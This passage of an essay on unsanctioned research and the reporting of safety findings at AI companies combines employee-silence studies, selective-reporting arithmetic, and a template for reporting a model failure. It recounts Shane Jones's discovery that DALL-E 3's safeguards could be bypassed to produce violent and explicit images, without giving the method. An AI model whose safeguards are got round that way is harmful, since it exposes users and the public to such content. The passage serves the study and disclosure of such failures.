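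The advice on framing is inconsistent. Ashford and Detert recommend presenting an issue as a positive opportunity rather than a response to a threat. The American Association for Physician Leadership article describes an analysis of more than 850 ideas from 350 hospital employees, in which managers were more likely to endorse proposals framed as either an opportunity or a threat than proposals framed as both. Across several studies, matching the frame to the manager's outlook raised the chance of endorsement by 15% to 18%. A researcher can therefore present a failed safety test as a threat. If they present it as an opportunity to improve the model, a busy executive may put it off.

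Ashford and Detert also advise people to suggest a fix when they raise a problem. If nobody yet knows how to remove a hazard, proposing a temporary restriction is enough.

### What to bring, ask for and record

For a product idea or a new training method, the two conversations need different preparation.

| | Direct manager | Decision makers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bring | A one-page account of the work, the results so far (including failures) and the resources used | The full results, a colleague's check of them, the cost of the next stage and any effect on official projects |
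| Ask for | The name of the person who can approve the work, and a date for taking it to them | Approval for a limited trial, a refusal with reasons, or a statement of what further evidence would settle the matter |
| Record | The date, what the manager heard and what they agreed to do | The decision, any conditions, who is responsible for the next step and when it is due |

An AI researcher should take particular care to account for the resources used, listing the computing jobs, the project each one was charged to, and the models and data involved. Bootleggers do not normally document what they spend, and sixteen of Masoudnia's interviewees had used resources that belonged to official projects or charged their own costs to those projects. The list is much easier to keep from the beginning than to reconstruct just before a presentation.

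Managers also usually want to know what money and people an idea needs, how hard it will be to get help from others, and whether it deserves their time and political capital, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership article. One emergency nurse proposed a better way of handling psychiatric and intoxicated patients, but her boss couldn't see how to make it happen because she hadn't worked out how to coordinate the police, social services and other outside groups it depended on.

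A hallway conversation leaves no record, so the employee should send the manager a short message afterwards on a company system. The employee might write, "I told you today about the evaluation I ran last week. You agreed to raise it with the head of research by Thursday." The manager can then correct any misunderstanding, and both of them know when to follow up.

A safety finding needs a shorter version of the same process. The researcher should present the result, say how certain it is, explain how to reproduce it and name the decision it might change. If the manager can't act, the researcher should speak to both the manager and the decision makers on the same day if possible. The researcher should ask for someone to check the result and decide on any temporary restriction.

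### When a disclosure stalls

A disclosure can stall after either conversation. After telling the manager, the employee should be able to name a decision maker who has heard about the work and say when that person will respond. If the manager says only that they have "mentioned it to a few people", the employee still doesn't know whether a decision maker has heard about it. When a disclosure stalls after the decision makers have been told, they usually praise the work without giving it money or staff, or ask for more data but won't say what result would satisfy them.

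The employee can first ask the manager for a new date or offer to present the work together. If that date passes too, the employee can ask for a meeting with the decision maker and tell the manager about it. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* gives a reason not to keep raising the matter with someone who can't help. Speaking up to a leader tends to benefit a unit when that leader is receptive and has the power to act, but it can do harm when no action follows.

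An early refusal of a product idea isn't always final. *The Voice Cultivation Process* (Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno) followed a healthcare team for 31 months and recorded 208 ideas that members raised with people who had more authority. Most were rejected at the time, but 49 ideas that had seemed to be rejected were eventually put into practice with help from other team members. An employee whose project is refused can look for similar support and ask what would change the decision.

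Research offers little guidance on how long to wait for a manager's reply about a safety finding. *Voice is not enough*, by Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues, says that theory about what happens after staff speak up is still at an early stage. The limit has to depend on the release date. If the release is on Friday and checking the result takes two days, someone with authority over the release needs to hear about it by Wednesday morning, whether or not the manager has replied.

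## Reporting safety and evaluation findings

Decision makers never heard about six of the 55 projects that Masoudnia's interviewees described in detail. Four had failed or shown no benefit to the company. A fifth was the backup that its author dropped when the official method worked. The sixth was the project whose author sensed that management wasn't interested. It had made good progress, although Masoudnia writes elsewhere that it took a direction of no benefit to the organisation. An employee who never asks management can't be sure whether such a project is promising or of no benefit.

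All six undisclosed projects came from the 19 interviewees who worked mainly in research or technology development. The other 36, in product development or general R&D, all disclosed the project they described. Exploratory work probably ends without a usable result more often, and it is also the work most like testing an AI model. Three of the six projects later became conference papers, so outsiders could read about work that the decision makers had never considered.

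Leaders deciding whether to release an AI model need the results of unsanctioned *evaluations*, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A researcher who spends a week trying and failing to get dangerous instructions out of a model has some evidence that the safeguards work, while one who succeeds has found a hole in them. If the researcher reports neither result, the company may release the model anyway. Quietly dropping a product idea is usually harmless by comparison. If an engineer secretly builds a new sensor that doesn't work, the company keeps selling the old one, and the main drawback is that somebody else may try the same thing later.

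A researcher who treated evaluations as these interviewees treated their projects would withhold results that showed no problems, because there would seem to be nothing to report. They would also withhold the most unwelcome results, because management would seem unlikely to accept them. In the timing model described earlier, the employee gains if decision makers approve the idea, but a safety finding doesn't offer that reward.

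### How selective reporting misleads leaders

Suppose researchers at a company privately run 40 evaluations of a model. Ten find a problem and 30 find none, so the true share of evaluations that find a problem is 25%. The table shows what leaders would see at two invented pairs of reporting rates.

| | Staff report 30% of problems and 60% of clean results | Staff report 90% of problems and 10% of clean results |
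| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems that leaders hear about | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Clean results that leaders hear about | 18 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Total reports | 21 | 12 |
| Share of reports showing a problem | 14% | 75% |
| Problems among the unreported evaluations | 7 of 19 (37%) | 1 of 28 (4%) |

The size of the distortion depends only on the ratio between the two rates. If staff report a share *a* of the problems and a share *b* of the clean results, then:

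Odds of a problem among the reports = true odds × a / b

The true odds of a problem in this example are 1 to 3. If staff report problems half as often as clean results, the odds among reports fall to 1 to 6, so one report in seven describes a problem. If they report problems nine times as often, the odds rise to 3 to 1. If they reported 40% of both, leaders would see four problems in 16 reports, which is the correct 25%, but would not learn about the other six problems.

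For a release decision, missing a particular hazard usually matters more than getting the percentage wrong. The company in the right-hand column is therefore much better off, because it has missed only one problem and the other company has missed seven. The distortion can still do harm, since leaders who believe that three tests in four go badly may delay a sound model or start to discount the warnings.

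The last row of the table applies when leaders hear nothing about an evaluation. In the right-hand column, an unreported evaluation almost certainly found no problem, while in the left-hand column it was more likely to have found one than an evaluation picked at random. Leaders can't tell from the reports alone which column they are in. Knowing how many evaluations staff had run would help a little. If staff ran 40 evaluations and reported 21, three of which found problems, the total number that found problems is between three and 22. That range is too wide for a useful estimate, but leaders would at least know not to treat the 14% of reports that showed problems as the failure rate. Such counts normally leave out unsanctioned evaluations.

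### What pushes a finding towards report or silence

Several features of a safety finding are likely to affect whether the researcher reports it.

| Feature | Favours reporting | Favours silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect on a release | A warning could still change the decision | A warning would delay a launch that colleagues have worked towards |
| Fix | The researcher can suggest one | Nobody knows how to remove the problem |
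| The researcher's job | Testing the model is part of it | The researcher had no approval, or usually works on something else |
| Reproducibility | A colleague can repeat the result | The failure appears only occasionally |
| Written record | It proves that the researcher gave a warning | It proves that the company knew, which might count against it in court |

Research on employee silence supports some of these expectations better than others. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought was important with their bosses. One interviewee worked at a not-for-profit organisation where staff generally didn't tell project directors about holes in the research process.

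The interviewees could give several reasons for staying silent. Twelve feared a label such as "troublemaker", eleven feared damaging their working relationships, and ten thought that speaking up would change nothing. Nine feared retaliation, such as losing their job or a promotion, and eight worried about harming someone else. Enforcing a company ban on retaliation would therefore not address most of these reasons.

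Milliken and colleagues recruited their interviewees from part-time MBA classes and told them the study was about when people raise problems with their superiors. People who had experiences of this to describe may have been more willing to volunteer. The figure of 34 out of 40 counts everyone who had ever kept quiet about something, not the share of concerns they withheld, so it can't be used for the reporting rates in the example above.

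**Effect on a release.** A finding that threatens a launch can raise several of these fears at once. Colleagues may lose months of work, the manager may look bad, and the researcher may be seen as obstructive. There may also be little time to check the result. Sources told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI staff had nine days to safety-test GPT-4o before its launch. A researcher who found a problem on the seventh day and spent two days repeating the test would have no time left to report it before launch.

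The best evidence on fixes and reproducibility comes from Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*. They studied largely unexamined beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate, first through interviews at a large corporation and then with a survey to check whether the beliefs were common elsewhere. In two further studies they developed questionnaires for five of the beliefs and found that these beliefs helped predict silence beyond what other known factors explained.

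One of the five beliefs is that an employee needs solid data or a solution before speaking up. The others are that the boss will take a suggestion as personal criticism, that nobody should go over the boss's head, that nobody should embarrass the boss, and that speaking up damages a career. Business Psychology describes people who hold the first belief as thinking that a proposed solution must solve the problem completely and that they must be able to answer every question fully. Someone who believed this would be least likely to report a hazard that nobody knew how to fix, which may be the most serious kind. The common advice to bring a remedy with a problem is sensible for most workplace ideas, but it could make this worse.

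Thirteen of the 40 people in Milliken and colleagues' study mentioned their own inexperience, short tenure or junior rank. About a quarter could speak only to certain people or about certain issues, and most of these were comfortable discussing their own tasks but not wider problems in the organisation. Fear may not be the main feeling behind this. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as finding that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". A researcher who was hired to make a model faster but tests its safety one evening could easily feel that way about reporting the results.

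Low status also seems to cause silence by itself. In a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries, Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in employees' silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* adds that the effect was much smaller when employees thought their supervisor was open to input.

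Concern about creating a written record is plausible but has the least support, since Milliken and colleagues' categories of reasons for staying silent don't include legal liability. A manager who worries about a lawsuit may prefer to discuss a hazard in person, and the researcher will then find it hard to prove later that they gave a warning.

### Whether problems are harder to report than clean results

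Psychologists call people's general reluctance to pass on bad news the *mum effect*, and Milliken and colleagues cite evidence that hierarchy makes it stronger. Edmondson writes in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* that she and Detert analysed interviews with more than 230 employees at one multinational technology company, and that people routinely held back good ideas as well.

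Fear does seem to matter more for reporting problems. Morrison's 2014 review *Employee Voice and Silence* notes a finding that *psychological safety*, the sense that speaking up won't bring punishment or embarrassment, is more closely connected with raising problems than with making suggestions. If that carries over to evaluations, frightened staff would hold back problems more than clean results, as in the left-hand column of the example.

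Unsanctioned evaluations might have the opposite bias. Someone who tests a model in their free time is probably looking for a fault, and may see a clean result as a failed project not worth reporting. That would produce the pattern in the right-hand column. Both biases could exist in the same company, and none of these studies measured how often staff report either kind of result.

Managers stay silent too, which matters when a finding has to pass through one. *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare* reports a survey of municipal managers in which 41% were often silent. Fear kept 37% silent more often than occasionally, and resignation kept 32% silent that often. Managers responsible for more than 30 employees had higher scores for every type of silence. Eldercare during the Covid pandemic is very different from AI research, but the survey gives researchers reason not to assume that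 a manager will find it easier to speak up.

This 41% is not comparable with the 34 out of 40 in the earlier study, because the researchers asked different questions. Healthcare researchers alone measure silence in many ways. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* covers 76 studies, and the most common general scale of people's motives for silence appeared in only nine of them.

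### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, tested AI image generators on his own initiative and reported his findings to the company. CNBC's *Microsoft AI engineer says Copilot Designer creates disturbing images* says he did the testing in his free time. ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials* reports that his job involved AI products for retail customers, so the subject was close to his ordinary work. He doesn't appear to have hidden the testing, so it counts as unsanctioned research but not bootlegging.

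In early December 2023, Jones found weaknesses in OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, that let users bypass its safeguards and make violent and explicit images, GeekWire reported. By his account, he told Microsoft, which advised him to report the finding to OpenAI. Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues* says he did so and got no response. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. A manager told him that Microsoft's legal team wanted the post deleted, and he reluctantly complied.

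In late January 2024, after fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online, Jones wrote to Washington state's attorney general. He met US Senate staff in February. O'Brien (2024) reported in the Associated Press article *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* that Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, on 6 March.

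By then Jones's main complaint was about Copilot Designer, a Microsoft tool built on DALL-E 3. He said the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualised image of a woman. According to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*, he told the regulator in a letter that he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and that Microsoft had refused. He also wanted the company to add disclosures to the product.

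Microsoft told the Associated Press that it appreciated his effort in testing its technology and had recommended he use its internal reporting channels. In January it had said that the techniques he shared "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its own image generators.

Much of this dispute is about which product and which failure each side meant. In December, Jones found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's model. Microsoft could be right that the same techniques failed against its own products, which had additional filters. In March, he complained that Copilot Designer produced harmful images in response to harmless prompts such as "car accident", which involve no attempt to bypass safeguards. Microsoft's January statement doesn't address that complaint. Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems in Copilot Designer, although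 both products used the same underlying model.

Several features of the finding favoured reporting. Anyone with access to the tool could try the prompts, the subject was close to Jones's job, and ChatGPT was evidence that better safeguards were possible. He reported early, and his difficulties came later, when Microsoft referred him to another company and then declined to withdraw the product. Reporting rates would not have shown this failure, because leaders can receive a finding and still not act on it to the employee's satisfaction.

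Most of the detail comes from Jones, and the companies' public statements don't explain what their own checks involved. The case is also unusual because it became public. Journalists are less likely to hear about an engineer whose employer fixed the problem, or one who decided to say nothing.

### OpenAI's economic researchers

The other case concerns an approved team at OpenAI, and the company's leaders knew about the team's work. The research was therefore sanctioned, and the case is relevant only to the incentives that other researchers at the company may face.

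In December 2025, four sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. At least two members of the economic research team had left over the issue. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in his farewell message of a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

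OpenAI disputed that account. Rob Friedlander, a spokesperson, said the team did rigorous analysis, including of where AI might cause disruption. Shortly after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on "hard subjects". He argued that because OpenAI had put AI into the world, it had a responsibility for the outcomes that an ordinary research institute doesn't have.

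Kwon's position is reasonable for a company deciding how to spend its money, but staff might hear it as a request to bring a solution with any bad news. Detert and Edmondson found that many employees already believe they need one. The reporting line may have a similar effect. The chief economist who oversees the team reports to the chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. A researcher might reasonably expect an executive responsible for the company's public position to care how a finding will make the company look.

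Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI's leaders on their readiness for more powerful AI, gave a milder account when he left in 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the limits on publishing had "become too much" for him, though he called some limits reasonable and said he had helped to write several versions of the company's policies. He had already told executives and the board a fair amount about the gaps he saw, so the limits didn't prevent him from speaking frankly inside the company. But giving that advice was his job, and a junior researcher with an unapproved evaluation might conclude from the same restrictions that it is best not to raise unwelcome results.

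None of this is evidence that anyone at OpenAI concealed a safety evaluation.

### What a usable report contains

A report of an unsanctioned evaluation has to let someone who has never heard of the work check it quickly. The entries below are for an invented case.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Model version | The 14 June internal build, with the same filters as the public app |
| Access used | My normal staff account, with computing time charged to the translation project |
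| Method | One prompt, 300 attempts at default settings. I judged the answers myself |
| Failures to reproduce | Six attempts produced dangerous instructions and 294 did not. A colleague tried 50 times and got none |
| Severity | A user without training could follow the instructions. I don't know whether they would work |
| Who else knows | My manager, since Tuesday, and the colleague who repeated the test. Nobody outside the company |

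A report should name the product and any filters around the model as well as the model version, since the same model can behave differently in two products. Without those details, the company may test a different setup and sincerely report that it found no problem, much as Microsoft and Jones seem to have been discussing different failures.

A result can be impossible to interpret if researchers leave out how they got access, which they may be tempted to do if they used another project's computing time. A failure in a version of the model with its safeguards switched off may be weak evidence of what customers can do, but it could matter a great deal if the company plans to give that version to a partner. Someone will probably ask about access anyway, and an incomplete answer then will cast doubt on the rest of the report.

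The method section should list the exact prompts and settings, the number of attempts, and the rule for deciding what counted as a failure. Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a single screenshot shows only that the model gave that answer once.

A failed attempt to reproduce a rare result may do little to refute it. In the example, the dangerous answer appeared in 2% of attempts. If that is the true rate, a colleague who tries 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The researcher should still report the colleague's result, because leaders may otherwise hear about it later and assume that the researcher hid it.

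Severity is separate from certainty. A failure that could injure many people may justify an immediate restriction even if it is rare, while frequent spelling errors do not. The researcher should describe who could be harmed and how, and admit any lack of expertise. If the output is dangerous, the researcher should summarise it in the report and keep the full text in a restricted file.

A list of the people who already know about the finding helps the recipient find someone to repeat the test. The recipient can also tell from the list whether the hazard may have spread beyond the company and whether anyone with authority over the release knows.

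A report on an evaluation that found no failures can use the same form, with a sentence or two under most headings. It should still give the number of attempts, because fifty attempts without a failure are weak evidence that a model is safe if the failure that leaders fear would appear only once in a hundred attempts.

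## How structure and incentives make staff disclose sooner or later

Staff with the same finding may report it at once in one company and hold it back in another. In the 2016 interview study in Iran, researchers looked directly for the reasons and sorted the 18 employees' answers into five groups.

| Group | Disclosure comes sooner with | Disclosure comes later with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | An outgoing personality, or a belief that hiding work is wrong | Low self-confidence, or a preference for having something concrete to show |
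| Managerial | Managers who involve themselves in the work and whom staff trust | Fear that a supervisor will take the credit |
| Organisational | Transparency, teamwork, clear values, and more concern for goals than for how people reach them | An individualistic culture, or confusion about what the organisation values |
| Industry | Strong competition and rapid change | Slower, less competitive business, by implication |
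| Idea | Closeness to the core business and to implementation | An idea outside the core business, or far from being usable |

The researchers also listed persistence, but it is unclear whether this trait speeds or delays disclosure, because a persistent person can keep improving an idea in secret as easily as keep presenting it.

These are themes from interviews, not measured effects. Nobody recorded how long each project stayed hidden, or compared similar projects under trusted and distrusted managers. It is also less clear than it seems whether some of these factors lead to earlier or later disclosure. An idea close to implementation has usually had more work done on it, so an employee who waits for that stage discloses late. One interviewee held back an expensive idea because management would certainly reject it at that point.

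The evidence that relaxed rules bring earlier disclosure is weak. The interviewee whose answer supports it described working freely, with nobody asking about the work. A person in that position has little to fear from disclosing a project but also little need to disclose it. The evidence that clear values bring earlier disclosure is stronger. Another interviewee was often unsure "whether to be creative or follow the rules", which would make a person hesitate to admit to a side project.

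Most bootleggers tell their direct manager before anyone else, and that manager is best placed to pass the work on. But an employee who fears losing the credit may keep the work from the manager. One interviewee worried that a supervisor would present the idea to top managers as his own.

### Starting, disclosing and succeeding

Most other studies of workplace rules don't measure disclosure. A rule change can affect how much hidden work people start, how much of it they disclose, and how much of it succeeds, and it can raise one of these while lowering another.

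Suppose researchers at a laboratory start 20 hidden projects a year. They disclose five within three months, and two of those succeed. The laboratory then relaxes its rules, and the next year they start 50 and disclose 20 within three months, of which three succeed. The share disclosed early has risen from 25% to 40%, but the number still hidden after three months has doubled from 15 to 30. The change would look like a modest improvement to someone counting successes and a mistake to someone looking at the success rate among disclosed projects, which fell from 40% to 15%, but neither figure measures how disclosure changed.

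### Unofficial projects and success at Neptune

The most detailed figures on success come from *Going Underground*. Criscuolo and colleagues interviewed 25 senior technical staff and 10 R&D managers at Neptune, and in 2010 surveyed all 600 senior scientists and engineers on its technical career ladder. They received 408 responses, of which 238 were complete enough to analyse.

The researchers measured success by Neptune's annual innovation rating. A committee of line managers compared each person with their peers, mainly on how their work had affected the company's sales and costs. In the sample, 24% had the top rating. Respondents reported their own ratings because the survey was anonymous and answers couldn't be matched to company records.

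The survey measured bootlegging in two ways. Respondents said how strongly they agreed with statements about, for example, running pet projects or using unofficial work to start official projects. They also estimated what share of a typical week they spent on unofficial side projects in the past year and three years earlier. The average for 2007 was 14%, almost as much as 3M officially allows.

Neither measure established that senior managers were unaware of the work. Criscuolo and colleagues used mild words such as "unofficial" because stronger ones might have discouraged people from answering. Their figures may therefore include work outside the roadmap that nobody was hiding.

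People who did more unofficial work were more likely to have the top rating. For someone who already had a top rating two years earlier and worked in one of the stronger units, scoring one standard deviation higher on the scale of statements raised the chance by 6%. An increase of one standard deviation in time, from 14% of the week to 23%, raised that person's chance by 17%. The increase in odds doesn't depend on the kind of person chosen, and is about 27% for the scale and nearly 100% for time.

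High ratings might lead to bootlegging, because successful engineers may earn more freedom to work on what they like. To address this, Criscuolo and colleagues included past ratings and ran a Granger test, which checks whether earlier values of one variable help predict later values of another. Unofficial time in 2007 helped predict the 2010 rating, even after accounting for the 2008 and 2009 ratings. Those ratings did not help predict unofficial time in 2010.

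The test makes the reverse explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because respondents estimated their 2007 hours in 2010, and those who had since won a top rating may have remembered their side projects better. The paper's results are mixed on whether a person can do too much side work. The benefit seemed to tail off at high levels when the work was measured by time, but it grew when the work was measured by the scale of statements.

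The benefit also depended on where people worked. In units with many top-rated staff, people who spent more time on unofficial work were more likely to get a top rating. The extra time made no difference in weak units, and it did not help where colleagues did little unofficial work. Criscuolo and colleagues suggest that successful units have more resources to spare, and that experienced bootleggers help others bring ideas back into the official system. Such help would affect disclosure directly, but they did not measure it. However, people who spent an average amount of time on unofficial work were less likely to get a top rating if their colleagues spent a lot.

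Partway through the study, Neptune introduced stricter procedures for selecting and evaluating early-stage projects. Afterwards, among people who had spent similar amounts of time on unofficial work in 2007, those who had increased it since were slightly less likely to get a top rating. A one-standard-deviation larger increase went with about 8% lower odds of a top rating, while a one-standard-deviation higher 2007 level still went with nearly 90% higher odds.

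Even that small effect may be less certain than it appears. The calculation grouped respondents by grade, and Neptune had only three grades in the sample. This method often understates uncertainty when there are so few groups. There was also no comparison group of staff whose procedures had stayed the same.

Criscuolo and colleagues think that people who expanded their unofficial work at such a time drifted away from the company's goals and found fewer colleagues willing to help. Another possibility is that they disclosed less. The committee could credit only work it knew about, so a good hidden project would have earned no credit unless it improved the person's official work, and the survey can't distinguish such a project from a failed one.

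### Management practices that increase bootlegging

In a survey reported in *Do formal management practices impact the emergence of bootlegging behavior?* (2014), Globocnik and Salomo found more bootlegging among employees who could choose the direction of their work, expected rewards for successful innovation, or were confident in their ability to develop new ideas.

Formal procedures for early ideas made employees more confident, which encouraged bootlegging, but also made them less likely to ignore official structures when promoting an idea or gathering resources for it. Employees can learn from a procedure how to build a convincing case, and then use that knowledge outside the procedure.

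Globocnik and Salomo's description of bootlegging includes bypassing formal channels to win over top management. If an engineer takes a hidden prototype straight to a vice-president, that would count as part of bootlegging, even though it discloses the work. A practice that reduces bootlegging in this sense might reduce hidden work, or it might only stop people from disclosing it unofficially.

The finding about rewards fits the timing model described earlier. If the gain from an approved, successful idea doubles from 100 to 200, the value of disclosing an untested idea at once rises from −6 to 4, which gives the employee some reason to do so. But the value of waiting rises from 24.2 to 60.2. Because the reward depends on success, a larger reward adds more to the value of gathering evidence than to the value of asking early.

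*Organizational Antecedents to Bootlegging* (Globocnik, Peña Häufler and Salomo, 2022) compared organisations using answers from 930 people in 124 firms. Bootlegging was more common where managers encouraged staff to pursue their own ideas, either through personal support or through idea management systems, which collect and assess proposals. Practices that steered staff towards a particular kind of innovation had less effect. Bootlegging was less common where senior managers were involved in innovation.

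Globocnik and colleagues attribute the effect of encouragement to structural strain. Firms with more bootlegging also had innovation portfolios that departed further from their existing work. Some hidden ideas had presumably come to light to affect those portfolios, but the comparison doesn't measure how many others stayed hidden, or for how long.

The result for senior management involvement may mean that staff start fewer projects of their own when a senior manager is close by. Or they may start just as many, but the projects no longer count as bootlegging because the senior manager knows about them. The Iranian interviewees thought that involved managers hear about ideas sooner, which favours the second explanation, but a company would need to count both secret and disclosed projects to find out.

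Some employees hide work for reasons other than strain. *The nature of underground innovation* (De Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann, 2025) distinguishes missionary, user and exploratory orientations, and describes behaviour that doesn't fit the usual account, in which an employee pursues the company's goals without enough resources. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Mining Underground Innovation* similarly reports that some employees want a quick solution to a problem in their own work, don't want to bother asking permission, or are just curious.

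People with these motives may not plan to seek approval. A researcher who writes a script to speed up their own experiments benefits as soon as it works, and a curious researcher is satisfied once they have an answer. More generous funding would give neither of them much reason to tell anyone. If the curious researcher was testing whether a model would deceive its users, the company could miss an important result.

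### Starting without permission at OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked on OpenAI's coding product Codex, described a company where much of this work needed no permission. He joined in May 2024, left in June 2025 and published his account that July. According to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*, when he arrived and asked about the next quarter's roadmap, colleagues told him there wasn't one. Small groups started projects without asking, and teams formed around those that "show promise". He compared each researcher to a "mini-executive".

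French-Owen wrote that most ideas for improving models began as small experiments and went into a larger training run if the results looked good (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Reflections on OpenAI*).

Most of this off-roadmap work probably wasn't bootlegging. If nobody needs permission to start, a researcher has less reason to hide a project and a strong reason to show colleagues an early result, because that is how a project gets more people. This arrangement should produce many starts and fairly early disclosure of anything that looks promising.

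Leaders may still not know what everyone is doing. French-Owen recalled that three or four prototypes of Codex were circulating before OpenAI decided to push for a launch. Leaders may have known about all of them and let them compete, or the groups may have accidentally duplicated each other's work. He also described internal chat channels divided by layers of permissions, and products that staff first heard about from the press. A researcher can be completely open with a small team while most of the company knows nothing about the project.

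Employees reveal a project when they recruit colleagues to it, but a safety evaluation may need only one person for an afternoon. No team will form around an evaluation that finds nothing, and colleagues may not be eager to join one that finds a serious problem. A culture of starting without permission could therefore produce more safety tests without bringing more of the results to the people who decide on a release. However, French-Owen reported seeing considerable work on practical risks such as abuse and biological weapons, so official safety work might fill this gap.

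This account comes from one person, who spent about a year at OpenAI and helped launch Codex, a product that the company badly wanted and that the team built in seven weeks. Someone whose idea was less related to OpenAI's main products might have found it much harder to attract a team.

### Computing time and the cost of asking

About half a year later, people in that position gave the Financial Times a different picture. Ten current and former employees told the paper, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. A former senior employee recalled feeling like a "second-class citizen" compared with the company's main bets. People familiar with the image and video teams said those teams also felt neglected, and one person said the company had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over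 the previous year.

The two accounts are compatible. A researcher can often begin a small experiment without approval but still need approval for the computing time to test it at scale. They then disclose the project when they request computing time, because they have to describe the project to get any. The chance of a refusal affects how long they put off asking.

Giving a researcher too little computing time to validate an idea may discourage openness more than refusing outright. The researcher has disclosed the project and is now officially expected to deliver a result, but still can't produce the evidence that would win more support. Next time, they may prefer to gather that evidence before disclosing the project, using computing time meant for something else. None of the people quoted described doing this.

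Evidence gathered in secret helps only if it could change the decision. People familiar with Jerry Tworek's dispute with OpenAI's leaders said that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing architecture was more promising. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expressed similar confidence in 2026, telling Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the question of how far text models could go had been "definitively answered". A good result from a small experiment may not persuade someone who objects to the whole direction.

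When evidence can't change the answer, the timing model predicts that the employee will abandon the idea. The model leaves out the option of taking the idea elsewhere. Tworek later said in a podcast interview reported by The Decoder that he had left to do risky fundamental research that was no longer possible at a company like OpenAI. A company that concentrates on one approach may have little hidden work on the alternatives because the people interested in them have left.

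OpenAI had reason to concentrate its resources. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent benchmarks. OpenAI's chief research officer rejected the employees' account. But if the employees are right about the refusals, the core business had become narrower, and the Iranian interviews suggest that people with ideas outside the core come forward later.

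Disclosing exploratory work can be less risky when experimenting is part of an employee's job. It was Boris Cherny's job on Anthropic's Labs team, so he risked very little by showing colleagues an early version of Claude Code. A researcher on another team at Anthropic might not have had that freedom.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle than access for many safety evaluations, which can consist of a few hundred prompts to an existing model. A researcher who needs an unreleased model, or a version without its usual filters, has to ask whoever controls it and may have to explain why. An official allowance for such tests would let the researcher ask for access before knowing whether the result will be welcome.

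### Publication review

A researcher who wants to publish has to show the paper to the company first, so publication review can reveal hidden work. This happens only if the researcher thinks the company might approve the paper.

Google DeepMind introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for publishing research in 2025, according to a Financial Times report based on seven current and former scientists and summarised in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). It also placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to an extract on Slashdot. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the 2017 papers on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind barred some papers altogether, including ones that compared its Gemini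 models unfavourably with competitors.

Embargoes and bans on publication affect the decision to disclose differently. If a new training method is embargoed for six months, its inventor can still expect to publish, though a competitor may publish it first. The company can also reward the inventor in other ways, since the method is useful to it. A researcher who finds that Gemini does worse than a competitor's model on some safety test may expect neither a publication nor much gratitude, and so has less reason to write up the result. Without a write-up, the result may never reach anyone senior.

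Reviewers can also discourage a finding without blocking it. In an older Reuters report, Dave and Dastin wrote that Google researchers softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes in a paper on understanding foreign languages, after company reviewers asked for a change. Google knew about the mistakes, so the change hid nothing from the company. But a researcher who has been through this may leave an awkward result out of the next draft, and then the reviewers won't see it either.

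Strict publication rules could conceivably help internal disclosure, because leaders may be more willing to hear a result if they know it won't be published without their consent. DeepMind could also require researchers to report unfavourable safety results internally whether or not they may publish them. The 2025 reports concern papers that management already knew about, so they don't show whether researchers began to keep more work to themselves.

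An employee gains little by keeping quiet about a fault that an outside evaluator is likely to find and publish, and the company gains from hearing about it first. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what such evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets.

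Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with decided what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but wasn't seeking approval over full reports. The more a company can remove from an evaluator's report, the less an employee needs to worry that an undisclosed fault will come out.

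### Whether looser rules bring earlier disclosure

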